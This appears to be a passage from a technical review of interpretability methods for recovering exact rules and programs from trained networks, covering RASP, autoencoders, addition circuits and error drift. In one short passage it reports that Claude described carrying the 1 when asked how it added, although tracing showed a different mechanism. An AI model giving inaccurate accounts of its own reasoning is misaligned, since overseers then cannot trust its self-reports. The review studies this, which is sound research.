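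The first part made no mistakes on the 80,000 test formulas, so the 0.004% figure is only the 3/n upper bound on its error rate. But putting a standard version of the clauses back into the network changed 4.2% of the answers, so the network's state evidently contains something else that affects the output.

For the 34 units, the simple lists match the final answer better but the internal state much worse. Testing only outputs would therefore favor the less accurate description of the internal state. A unit counts as active above 0.5, but Palumbo and colleagues had to set active units to 2 when translating the descriptions back into the network. Without this boost, the replacement changed up to 24.9% of answers with decision trees and 13.5% with simple lists.

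They also checked the Fourier account of the network that adds modulo 113. The account matched the network on every test input, but only when they treated two internal states as equal if both had the same effect on the later computation. When they instead rounded the middle step's values to one decimal place, the program's state was wrong on every input. For networks with continuous values, the result of a step-by-step check can depend almost entirely on how the values are rounded.

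### How many interventions are enough?

All these accuracies are estimates from limited samples. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many trials it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. It defines a certificate as a statistical procedure that asserts a false claim with probability at most α, whatever the true mechanism is. This is weaker than a proof, which allows no errors.

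The cost depends on how easily the experiments can distinguish the true mechanism from one that would make the claim false. Let P_a be the distribution of results of experiment a under the true mechanism, and Q_a its distribution under a rival for which the claim is false. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P_a ‖ Q_a) is the average evidence against the rival from one trial, measured as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. If the experimenter spends a share w_a of the trials on each experiment, the information distance is

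D* = max over w of min over rivals of Σ w_a KL(P_a ‖ Q_a)

D* is the evidence per trial against the rival that is hardest to rule out, with the best choice of experiments. Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, because rivals may come arbitrarily close. If D* is zero, no certificate can assert the claim with probability above α, however much data it uses. If D* is positive, a certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average.

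For example, the claim might be that swapping a certain set of units works more than 90% of the time. If the true rate is 95%, the alternative hardest to rule out is a rate of 90%, and D* is 0.0167. With α = 0.05, the minimum is 3.0/0.0167, or about 180 trials. If the true rate is 91%, the minimum is about 5,200 trials. The gap between the true rate and 90% is then five times smaller and the minimum about 29 times larger, close to the inverse-square law that the team derives.

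Experiments that look only at outputs cannot always distinguish two mechanisms. He, Wu and colleagues constructed a recurrent network and a chain without feedback whose outputs have the same probabilities for every input at the chosen delay. No number of input-output trials at that delay can tell them apart, but recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct one after about 17 trials.

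Trained networks also differ in ways that their accuracy doesn't show. The team trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to read six-bit sequences and report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. In the swap experiment, a network read three bits of a base sequence and, separately, three bits of a source sequence. The team then replaced the values of some units in the base run with their values from the source run, and the network continued with three shared bits. The swap succeeded if the answer was correct for the source's three bits followed by the shared ones.

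There are only 512 combinations of bits and 64 possible sets of units, so the team calculated every success rate exactly. The smallest set that worked more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

In larger models, the team had to estimate the rates. Testing on 100 prompts and taking the result at face value led to false claims 38% of the time when the true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold. The certificates made no false claims in 3,600 trials. They also confirmed 220 of 223 claims about language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. For recalling capital cities, one model needed exactly two attention heads and two related models needed exactly three. One successful set is enough to show that a few heads suffice, but showing that no pair was enough required ruling out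 every pair, which took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions.

Certifying a circuit doesn't establish that the network has learned the rule. In half of the 512 combinations, the base and the source have the same parity, so the swap shouldn't change the answer. A set of units could therefore pass the 90% threshold while failing on almost 20% of the swaps that should change it. A certificate identifies units that carry the parity from one part of the sequence to the next, but it doesn't show how the network updates the parity with each new bit. The evidence for the rule itself is still the networks' accuracy, which covers only the 64 possible six-bit sequences.

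## How are variables and programs recovered from transformers?

Swap tests can only be run once there is a program to test. Finite state machines are a natural way to describe what a recurrent network does, but for a long time there was no similar way to describe what a transformer does.

### A language shaped like a transformer

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) proposed a language called RASP to fill this gap. Every variable in RASP is a sequence with one value for each position of the input. A program starts with two sequences, the input tokens (symbols or words) and their position numbers, and builds new ones from them.

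RASP's elementwise operations calculate a new value at each position from the values already there. They correspond to a transformer's MLPs, the layers of nonlinear units that process each position separately. Two other operations, "select" and "aggregate", mirror attention by moving information between positions. "Select" compares every pair of positions and marks those that meet a condition, and "aggregate" averages the values at the marked positions.

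A program reverses the word "hey" by selecting, for each position i, the position n − 1 − i, where n is the word's length and positions are numbered from 0. Position 0 selects position 2, position 1 selects itself, and position 2 selects position 0. Aggregating the selected tokens gives "yeh".

Attention computes averages, so RASP has to count indirectly. It finds the input length n by averaging a variable that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere, which gives 1/n, and then inverting the result. The averages for lengths 10 and 11 differ by 0.009, but those for 100 and 101 differ by less than 0.0001. RASP's arithmetic is exact, so the program is right at any length, but a network that follows the same program with approximate numbers has less room for error as inputs get longer.

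RASP also has no loops whose length depends on the input, because transformers don't have any. The RASP compiler can work out from a program how many layers and attention heads a transformer needs to run it. Weiss and colleagues used this to train a two-layer transformer on a counting task. They trained it on the program's attention patterns as well as on the answers, and it reached 99.9% accuracy with patterns much like the program's. This shows that a transformer can learn the program when it is trained on those patterns, but not that it can find the program from examples alone.

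*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) introduced RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP for transformers that can only attend to earlier positions, as language models do. This work led to the conjecture that transformers trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones if the task has a short RASP program.

### Networks with a known answer

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Researchers know which program a compiled network implements, so they can check an interpretation against it. They usually can't do this for a trained network, because nobody knows what program it has learned.

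One of the example programs calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input x, a, c, x, it first marks each x, giving 1, 0, 0, 1, and then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, ½, ⅓, ½. Tracr turns the first step into an MLP and the second into an attention head. The resulting network has a residual stream of 14 numbers, of which twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction.

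Tracr gives each variable its own set of directions, at right angles to those of every other variable. This makes a compiled network easy to read but unlike a trained one. Compiled networks also have no layer normalisation (LayerNorm). To make their networks more realistic, Lindner and colleagues compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions by freezing the network's weights and training only a matrix that translates between the larger space and the smaller one. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary variables and stored less important ones in superposition.

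Known programs are most useful for calibrating a method before applying it to networks whose programs are unknown. Sun and Toneva first showed that their similarity measure could distinguish hand-written sorting programs from counting programs, then used it to compare language models on the task with Mary and John. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models use another. Similarity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

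### Translating a trained transformer into RASP

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) works in the other direction, translating ordinary trained transformers into RASP programs. The method first rewrites the network in coordinates that already have a meaning.

Before the first layer, the hidden state at position i is

hᵢ = Etᵢ + Ppᵢ

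Here tᵢ is a list with a 1 in the place for the current token and 0 everywhere else, and pᵢ does the same for the position. The matrices E and P are the learned embeddings. An attention head scores how relevant position j is to position i with the formula hᵢᵀQᵀKhⱼ, where Q and K are weight matrices. Substituting for h splits this score into four terms:

tᵢᵀ(EᵀQᵀKE)tⱼ + tᵢᵀ(EᵀQᵀKP)pⱼ + pᵢᵀ(PᵀQᵀKE)tⱼ + pᵢᵀ(PᵀQᵀKP)pⱼ

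Each bracket is a readable table. The first has a row and a column for every token, and each entry is the score that one token assigns to another. The other three contain the corresponding scores for tokens and positions.

These tables also avoid the arbitrary choice of basis. If we change the hidden state to Ah, then E becomes AE, while Q and K become QA⁻¹ and KA⁻¹. In the product EᵀQᵀKE, every A meets its inverse and cancels, so the table stays the same. Nobody has to search for the right directions as MIPS does. (The output of an MLP has no such ready-made labels, so it initially stays in the network's own coordinates.)

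The derivation ignores layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the hidden state and divides by its standard deviation. The division is a problem because the standard deviation depends on the input. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that scaling by a fixed factor can replace the division with a negligible change in the network's behaviour. They prove that if the replacement is exact, the RASP program computes the same function as the network.

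That program is far too long to read because it needs a separate variable for every route through the layers. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol, a network with one layer and four heads gave a program of 56 lines, and one with four layers and four heads gave a program of 16,201,616 lines.

The second step shortens the program. The team attach a trainable gate to each part of the program and look for the smallest set of parts that preserves the network's predictions. They then try to replace the remaining tables and MLPs with simple operations from a library, such as "attend to the previous position" or "put a 1 at the largest entry and 0 elsewhere". If no operation fits a table, they look for a sparse table with integer entries to replace it, which is a form of snapping. Both programs for the most frequent symbol shrank to the same three lines.

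### A program for copying

One network learned to copy a list in which no token occurs twice. In words, the extracted program is:

a = the token at the previous position

b = the token at the position where a equals the current token

next token = b

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has just written 14. At the position of 23, the variable `a` holds the previous token, 14. This matches the current token, so the program writes 23 next. Special cases for the separator and the end marker start and stop the copying. Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in language models.

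The program also shows that the rule can fail when a number repeats, which a test on lists without repetitions could not reveal. In the list 14, 6, 23, 6, 9, two positions follow a 6, so the attention would be split between 23 and 9.

Another network, which counts up from one number to a second, finds each next number in a table that maps 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and so on. The table gives the same results as "add 1" for the numbers in the network's vocabulary, but it stores each number's successor separately and covers no other numbers.

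A third program checks nested brackets up to four levels deep. It must test whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, but attention provides only their shares of the input. One extra bracket in a string of 150 changes these shares by less than 0.007. The network was correct on every string up to length 100 and on 98.3% of those between 101 and 150. One possible reason for the errors is that an extra bracket changes the shares less in longer strings.

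### What counts as a match

Huang and colleagues call a program "causally faithful" if it makes the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of inputs. Every predicted token has to match, so this criterion is strict for tasks with long outputs. If disagreements were independent across tokens, matching 90% of 70-token outputs would take about 99.85% agreement on each token.

The extracted program is still far from an exact description of the network. The copying network gets 0.9% of the longest lists wrong, while its program's output may differ from the network's on up to 10% of all inputs. All of the network's mistakes could fall within that 10%, so the program might copy every list correctly and be no help in explaining why the network sometimes fails.

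The team trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. For each task, the next table shows one of the networks that did best on long inputs:

| Task | Correct up to length 50 | Correct at 101–150 | Program found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 100% | 99.7% | yes |
| Majority of bits | 100% | 100% | yes |
| Three interleaved majorities | 100% | 97.9% | yes |
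| Sorting | 97.8% | 100% | yes |
| Counting up | 100% | 99.3% | yes |
| Copying, no repeated token | 100% | 99.1% | yes |
| The same, in reverse | 100% | 99.6% | yes |
| Copying, no repeated pair | 100% | 99.8% | yes |
| Copying any string of two symbols | not given | 0% | no |
| Parity | 93.9% | 63.2% | no |
| Binary addition | 50.0% | 0% | no |

The best network for addition got only half of its sums right, even at the lengths it was trained on, so the method was never tested on a working adder. The result therefore doesn't show that the method would fail to decompile a transformer that adds correctly.

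### Do only networks that generalise contain programs?

In these tests, the method could decompile every network that handled the longest inputs well and none of the others. For copying without repetitions, a four-layer network was perfect up to length 50 but got nothing right beyond length 100, and the method found no program for it. Huang and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that networks generalise when they have learned a short program.

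Part of the contrast, though, comes from how the team measured it. A program had to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, and a short program is unlikely to reproduce the erratic answers that a failing network gives at some of those lengths. The team checked this with six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs but failed on long ones. When they compared program and network only up to length 50, they could decompile three of the six. For the other three, fixing the normalisation factor still reduced the match to almost zero. So a network can be right on nearly every short input without containing a program that this method can find.

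The team trained networks on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Conversely, 14 networks generalised to long strings, but the method found programs for only nine of them. One of the five failures was the language of strings that repeat a single letter and have a length divisible by four. That network was right on every test string, but it relied on the division in layer normalisation, which the method has to remove. Failing to find a program is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

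Repeating the training with ten random seeds per task further weakened the link between generalising and being decompilable. On one copying task, all ten networks generalised but only seven could be decompiled. On the interleaved majorities task, two could be decompiled although none generalised. Still, different seeds often gave the same program. All ten networks trained on the majority of bits did so, even though pruning had left six different sets of components.

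### Learned features in large language models

Huang and colleagues doubt that a short RASP program could describe a whole language model, though the model may contain such programs for particular tasks. Tokens and positions are also poor coordinates for a model's later layers, where the model has computed most of the variables itself. Researchers therefore usually train a second network to find the variables.

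A sparse autoencoder takes a hidden state h and tries to reproduce it from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once:

features = φ(W₁h + b₁)

h ≈ W₂ · features + b₂

The function φ sets most features to zero, for instance by applying ReLU or by keeping only the largest values. One autoencoder for GPT-2 describes hidden states of 768 numbers with 24,576 features. A transcoder has the same form, but it takes an MLP's input and approximates the MLP's output. In both cases, researchers commonly use another language model to label each feature based on the texts that activate it.

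A program written in these features describes the replacement network, which only approximates the original, so the original may not follow the program exactly. The features also depend on the training run. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. In one with about 131,000 features, trained on part of the Llama 3 8B model, only about 30% of the features also appeared with another seed.

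The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) that larger autoencoders learn some features that smaller ones miss entirely. They also trained autoencoders on the features, and many features split into parts. For example, a feature for Einstein split into features such as science and Germany. So an autoencoder doesn't provide a complete list of variables, and those it finds may not be basic.

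We know how any two bases of an integer lattice are related, but nothing comparable connects the features from two training runs. Readable labels don't show which features form the right basis either. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) cites a study by Heap and colleagues in which autoencoders for untrained transformers got labelling scores similar to those for trained ones.

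### How stable are the features?

Ladner and Althoff tested whether a model's most active features stay the same when the text is reworded. They took sentences from Wikipedia, chose a word with many meanings in each, and paraphrased the text before it. The paraphrases ranged from replacing one word with a synonym to having a language model rewrite the sentence. They then compared the 20 most active features for the chosen word before and after, using the Jaccard index. This is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists, or k/(40 − k) if the lists share k features.

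When one word was replaced with a synonym, the average index across layers ranged from 0.37 for GPT-2's autoencoder to 0.79 for its transcoder. Full rewrites lowered the range to 0.13–0.54. An index of 0.37 corresponds to about 11 shared features, and 0.13 to fewer than five. The other models, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, fell in between or matched the upper end.

However, these numbers are a worst case that real paraphrases may never reach. For each sentence, the team recorded the hidden states of all its paraphrases and took the smallest box containing them, bounded by the minimum and maximum of each coordinate. They then searched this box for the point that changed the top 20 features the most. In 768 dimensions, the box contains a vast number of coordinate combinations that no sentence produces.

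The same caution applies to their most striking example, a request about how someone could "culture a sample" in a laboratory. Four of the eight most active features concerned biology, and all four disappeared after "someone" became "somebody". But the team got this result by searching the box for a point that suppressed those four features, so the example shows that the features can be attacked at that layer but doesn't show that the synonym alone hid them.

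Ladner and Althoff calculate a number δ and prove that, at every point in the box, each coordinate of the replacement's output is within δ of the original's. For GPT-2's autoencoder, they could certify a δ below 1 at layer 1, which is about as much as the model's own hidden states changed under attack. The certified δ grew in later layers. Attacks also produced larger differences there, so loose proofs don't fully explain the increase.

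The certified bounds also grow quickly with the size of the box. For boxes that extended equally far in every coordinate at layer 6, the median bound was 11 for a distance of 0.01, 320 for 0.1, and 51,200 for 0.5, which is sound but too large to be useful.

Training the autoencoder to keep its worst-case error small reduced the bound for the paraphrase boxes by about 90%, but the same kind of training raised the bound for the smallest equal-sided boxes from 11 to 30. Even after retraining, the team could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that they stay in the top 20 throughout the box.

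GPT-2 predicts a different next word for 21% of the mildest paraphrases. If the model's computation changes, a faithful set of features should change with it. Stability alone proves little, because a replacement that always gave the same 20 features would be perfectly stable. To verify an exact rule, we would need to know that δ is too small to change any answer, which these bounds don't establish.

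### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) write the weights as a sum of components. They train the components to be simple, to add up to the original weights, and to let the network process each input with only a few of them. This addresses the problem of leaving part of the network unaccounted for, because the components together make up all of its weights.

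Their method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including one with more features than dimensions, but it required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) reduced both problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, which randomly switches off components that should not matter for an input and checks that the output stays the same. They also tested it on small models with known mechanisms, so these results don't show whether it can find an exact rule in a language model.

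### How language models add

Addition is a good test for all these methods because we know the rule and can check every answer. Researchers have given several descriptions of how language models add, and none of them matches the ripple-carry procedure.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined individual MLP units in models such as Llama 3 8B. They found that many units respond to simple patterns, such as a result within a certain range or with a certain remainder, and raise the scores of answers that fit. Switching off the units for a pattern mainly reduced accuracy on problems where that pattern applied. They call this collection of units a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither follow a general algorithm nor simply memorise answers.

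A bag of heuristics can still be exact on a limited domain. For 36 + 59, the patterns "between 90 and 99" and "ends in 5" leave only 95. Showing that the model is always right requires checking that the correct answer gets the highest total score for every pair of numbers. The individual patterns don't guarantee this, and ranges learned for small numbers don't extend to larger ones.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix. It combines a straight line with circles on which the numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100. They propose that the models add with the clock method, known from modular addition. Replacing a number's activations with the fitted helix largely preserved the models' answers.

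These circles could supply the patterns in the bag. The circles for 2 and 5 together determine the last digit. For example, an odd number divisible by 5 must end in 5. Neighbouring numbers are 72 degrees apart on the circle for 5 but only 3.6 degrees apart on the one for 100, so noise is much less likely to corrupt the last digit than the position within the hundred. But the helix is an approximate fit, and Kantamneni and Tegmark have better evidence for the variables than for the steps, because they could not identify exactly how the MLPs turn two helices into the helix for the sum.

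Later work suggests that models reuse this mechanism. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues argue in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) that Llama uses base-10 addition even for cyclic concepts, where modular addition might seem more natural. Ladner and Althoff cite this result as an example of a circuit found in the model itself rather than in a replacement model.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used a replacement model built from transcoders to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described carrying the 1, as taught in school, so its explanation did not match the method they had traced. The tracing is limited because it corrects the replacement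 model's errors separately for each prompt and explains one calculation at a time.

The two paths give an exact answer only if the estimate is within 5 of the true sum, because numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart. If the true sum is 95, an estimate of 92 leads to the right answer, but an estimate of 89 leads to 85. The network is snapping its estimate to the nearest number with the correct last digit. For sums near 100, the estimate can be off by almost 5%, but for sums near a million, two such paths would need an estimate accurate to 0.0005%. A procedure that carries digit by digit needs no more precision for long numbers than for short ones, as long as it rounds each carry to 0 or 1.

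## What do small numerical errors do to a learned rule?

A network trained to add rounds each carry to 0 or 1 only if it has learned to. Otherwise a carry of 0.98 may become 0.95 at the next digit and drift further from 1 at later digits. This raises two separate questions about an extracted program, which are whether it would still be right if its constants were slightly different and whether the network still follows it when the network's own values are slightly off.

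The adder that MIPS extracted tolerates some error in its threshold. It sets the carry to 1 if the sum of three bits is greater than 1. That sum is always 0, 1, 2 or 3, so a threshold of 1.3 or 1.9 would work just as well. A program that counts is much more sensitive to errors in its constants.

### A counter that drifts

A recurrent network can count its steps by adding 1 to its hidden state each time. Suppose training gets the weight on the old state almost right:

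h(t) = w · h(t − 1) + 1, with h(0) = 0 and w = 0.999

We read the count by rounding h to the nearest integer. At each step the state first loses a thousandth of its value, so the losses get bigger as the count rises. Adding up the series gives h(t) = 1000(1 − 0.999ᵗ):

| Step | Hidden state | Rounded count |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.955 | 10 |
| 20 | 19.811 | 20 |
| 32 | 31.509 | 32 |
| 33 | 32.477 | 32 |
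| 100 | 95.208 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 632.305 | 632 |

The count is right through step 32 and wrong from step 33 on. However long the network runs, its state never reaches 1,000.

MIPS rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer, so it would turn 0.999 into 1. The resulting program adds exactly 1 at each step and is correct for lists of any length. Michaud and colleagues used lists of 10 or 20 items in their benchmark. On a list of 20, this network is never off by more than 0.19, so it would agree with the program on every test, even though the program is more accurate.

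Any weight between 0.9974 and 1 would pass on lists of 20. On lists of 10, even a weight of 0.99 would pass, although that network goes wrong at step 11. Testing the network on longer lists would expose the problem. So would checking the weight before snapping it, because a weight of 0.999 is enough to predict the failure at step 33.

### When errors stay small

Let e(t) be the distance between the network's hidden state after t steps and the exact state that the program prescribes. The network's update multiplies an existing error by at most some factor L, and its imperfect weights add a new error of at most η:

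e(t) ≤ L · e(t − 1) + η

If the error starts at zero, applying this t times gives

e(t) ≤ η(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵗ⁻¹)

When L is less than 1, the sum in brackets stays below 1/(1 − L), so the error stays below η/(1 − L) however long the input is. If this is less than half the spacing between neighbouring exact states, rounding always recovers the right symbol. For a spacing of 1, the limit is 0.5:

| L | η | Largest possible error |
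|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | stays below 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.001 | can reach 0.5 after 500 steps |
| 1.1 | 0.001 | can pass 0.5 after 42 steps |
| 2 | 0.001 | can pass 0.5 after 9 steps |

The first network's errors are a hundred times larger than the others', but it is the only one that is safe at every length.

These are worst cases, in which every error pushes the same way. With L = 1, independent random errors of about 0.001 would typically need some 250,000 steps to add up to 0.5, because they partly cancel. A slightly wrong weight gives no such relief, since it pushes the same way each time. (The η term also has to cover the computer's own rounding, the subject of the next section.)

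The value of L depends on the basis. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) can make an error ten times larger in one step, because it multiplies the second number by 10 when computing the new first number. If we multiply the second number by 40 and adjust the matrix to match, its rows become (0.5, 0.25) and (0, 0.5), and L falls to 0.64. The network hasn't changed, but in the new coordinates we can prove that its errors stay bounded. We also have to measure η and the spacing in those coordinates.

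### Why a bit lasts and a count drifts

The drifting counter fails even though its L is 0.999, which is less than 1, because its η has no fixed limit. From an exact count of n, the network moves to 0.999n + 1 instead of n + 1, an error of 0.001n that grows with the count.

A linear update can't avoid this, because it scales errors and the gaps between counts by the same factor. If it moves a slightly wrong 5 closer to the correct 5, it also moves 5 closer to 6. Keeping the counts a full unit apart requires L = 1, so errors don't shrink.

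Rotations have the same weakness. A network that counts modulo 8 by turning a point 45 degrees per step can tolerate an error of up to 22.5 degrees. If it has learned to turn 45.1 degrees instead, the error reaches that limit after 225 steps.

A nonlinear update can shrink errors around each exact state while keeping the states apart. For example, a unit can store one bit with the update

h(t) = tanh(2h(t − 1))

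The function tanh saturates, meaning that it flattens out as its output approaches 1 or −1. This unit has two stable states, at 0.957 and −0.957. If an error of 0.1 moves the first to 0.857, the next two updates reduce the error to 0.020 and then 0.004. For this unit, L only has to be small near the two stable states. Around zero, the update doubles distances, which pushes positive and negative values apart.

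The unit also still works with a wrong weight. Changing the 2 to 1.9 moves the upper state from 0.957 to 0.947, where it stays indefinitely. Subtracting 0.5 inside the tanh at every step doesn't flip the bit either. The weight must be greater than 1, or both states collapse to zero. Christian Omlin and Lee Giles derived similar conditions for whole finite state machines, showing how large the weights must be for saturating units to keep the states apart on strings of any length.

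A hard threshold removes the error completely, so L is 0. A ReLU unit does the same for values safely below zero, which may help explain how van Rossem and Saxe's parity network stayed correct over 10,000 bits.

### Are the states in the network or in the measurement?

Drifting states have been a problem since researchers first extracted programs from networks. In the early 1990s, Watrous and Kuhn trained networks to recognise simple sets of binary strings in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*. They reported solutions that worked for strings of any length and described a method for extracting a finite automaton (a machine with a finite number of states that accepts or rejects strings). Giles and colleagues did similar work around the same time.

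In Omlin and Giles's 1996 version, the researcher divides the range of each hidden number into equal intervals. This cuts the hidden space into boxes, and each box counts as one state. To fill in the transition table, the researcher takes one hidden state from each box and records which box it moves to for each input symbol.

*Fool's Gold* (Kolen, 1993) objects that extraction can return "illusory finite state descriptions" and names two conditions that make this possible. One is sensitivity to initial conditions, where tiny differences between hidden states grow. The other is the discrete measurement itself, which can make a continuous process look like a computation.

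For example, suppose the hidden state is a number between 0 and 1 that doubles at each step and drops its whole part, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4. An observer splits the range at 0.5 into two halves, A and B. The values 0.2 and 0.3 are both in A, but 0.2 leads to A and 0.3 leads to B. A transition table built from one sample per interval would record whichever transition the observer happened to sample. Finer intervals don't help, because with four, eight or a thousand equal intervals, values in each interval still lead to two different intervals. The observer can always produce an automaton, but it soon stops matching the network.

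In this example L is 2. If instead L is less than 1 near each state, and the error bound is below half the spacing, the hidden states stay in separate clusters for strings of any length. Any partition that keeps the clusters apart then gives the same automaton. Tight clusters on short strings are weaker evidence, because slow drift may become visible only on longer strings.

Weiss and colleagues tried the box method on networks with 50 or more hidden numbers, using only two intervals per number. After 1,000 seconds, the method had often produced more than 60,000 states without finishing. The unfinished automata covered almost no strings of length 1,000, but were often more than 99% accurate on the strings they did cover. That accuracy is weak evidence that they had captured a rule, because even the smallest network had 2⁵⁰ boxes. With that many boxes, each hidden state could have had its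 own, and the automaton would then have only recorded what the network did.

### Extraction by queries

Weiss and colleagues' own method uses L* rather than fixing the boxes in advance. L* is Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning an automaton from a teacher's answers to two kinds of query. For a membership query, the teacher says whether a given string belongs to the language. For an equivalence query, the teacher says whether a proposed automaton is correct and gives a counterexample if it isn't.

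A network can answer membership queries by classifying the string. Equivalence queries are harder, because nobody can run the network on infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues therefore build a second automaton by dividing the network's hidden space into a few regions, and compare it with the automaton from L*. When the two disagree on a string, they run the network on it. If the L* automaton is wrong, the string becomes a counterexample. If the second automaton is wrong, the method splits one of its regions in two and starts the comparison again.

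This answers part of Kolen's objection. Every state in the final automaton exists because the network treated particular strings differently, so a poor partition can't add spurious states. But the two automata can agree and both differ from the network, so, as Weiss and colleagues state, their agreement doesn't guarantee equivalence to the network.

The method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds for each of seven standard test languages, all of which need at most five states. Balanced parentheses were harder because checking them requires counting how many are open, which no finite automaton can do for unlimited depth. Two networks had reached 100% accuracy on about 44,600 training strings, nested up to 11 deep. L* produced a series of automata that were correct up to some depth, and each counterexample extended that depth by one level.

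At depth 8, the method found a string with unbalanced parentheses that one of the networks accepted. Random sampling found no such string in 400 seconds, and the automaton it extracted for that network reached only depth 2. The network had therefore not learned to count reliably even at depths it was trained on, so drift on long inputs alone can't explain its failure.

Finite automata may also be the wrong kind of description for such networks. Wiles, Blair and Bodén argue in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that recurrent networks can learn languages that no finite automaton can process, by using the path their activations take through the hidden space instead of a fixed set of regions. An automaton extracted from such a network would be right only up to some depth, even if the network counted perfectly.

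*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) applies the approach to transformers. A Moore machine is a finite state machine with an output for each state. Equivalence queries are also intractable in general for transformers.

### Transformers that forget one bit

A transformer can avoid drift by attending directly to the position where a value was written, instead of passing the value from step to step. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, tested how reliably transformers do this on one of the simplest memory tasks.

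Each string in the task is a sequence of write, ignore and read instructions, each followed by a bit. After "read", the network must output the bit from the latest "write". For "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the answer is 0. The training strings had 256 instructions, with a write about every ten. Besides ordinary test strings, the team used sparse ones, with a write about every hundred instructions, and dense ones, with a write about every two. The sparse and dense sets each contained roughly 350,000 reads.

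Almost all the transformers were perfect on the ordinary test strings. On the sparse and dense ones they made occasional errors, at rates that varied widely between random seeds and even within a single training run. An LSTM made no errors in any of 100 training runs, although it had only 133,000 parameters, compared with 19 million for the study's standard transformer, and trained for one-twentieth as many steps.

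Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers looking for a fix. Heavy dropout on the embeddings, which randomly blanks out some of their values during training, reduced errors on sparse strings about a hundredfold. Penalising attention that was spread over many positions also helped a lot. Training on both sparse and dense strings was the only method that produced networks without detectable errors, and it did so in just 6 of 25 runs.

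One cause the team considers is that attention becomes diluted in longer strings. Suppose an attention head scores the latest write 8 points higher than each of n other positions. The write then gets a share of e⁸/(e⁸ + n) of the attention, which is 86% for n = 500 but only 37% for n = 5,000. The margin shrinks even though no error has built up from step to step. To keep the share constant, the difference in scores would have to grow with the logarithm of n.

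The networks also failed on dense strings, where the latest write is close by, so dilution can't be the whole explanation. Concentrating the attention on one position doesn't fully solve the problem, because it may be the wrong position. A small transformer trained on strings of length 500 attended to the right write early in a string of more than 800 symbols, but towards the end its attention had drifted to recent positions that held no useful information.

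On parity, too, van Rossem and Saxe's recurrent network (2025) did far better on long strings than the transformers of Huang and colleagues (2026), although the two studies trained their networks differently. Liu and colleagues caution that recurrent networks may fail at distances much longer than those tested.

### Rounding between steps

Rounding the hidden state after every step keeps errors from carrying over, so L is 0 and each step only has to be accurate to within half the spacing.

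Rounding makes the drifting counter much more accurate, but not exact. With w = 0.999, it now stays correct through step 500 instead of step 32. At a count of 500, the update gives 500.5, and the counter gets stuck at 500 or 501, depending on how it rounds ties. It fails because η again grows with the count. Storing the count as binary digits would solve this, because each digit and each carry is 0 or 1 however large the number gets.

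*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves a guarantee for a system of this kind. A network with one hidden layer performs a single step of the algorithm. The system rounds each output to 1 if it is positive and to 0 otherwise, then feeds the result back in as the next input. The network needs only 40 training examples to learn to add two ten-digit binary numbers. Each example shows what to do with one combination of a few bits.

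The proof uses a theory of infinitely wide networks. Over random starting weights, each output of such a network follows a bell curve with a known mean μ and variance σ². Back de Luca and colleagues show that the sign of μ identifies the correct bit, but a single network's output may fall on the wrong side of zero. They therefore average N separately trained networks, which divides the variance by N. With k′ as the length of the encoded input, all the bits in one step are right with probability at least 1 − δ if

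N ≥ 8 · max(σ²/μ²) · ln(2k′/δ)

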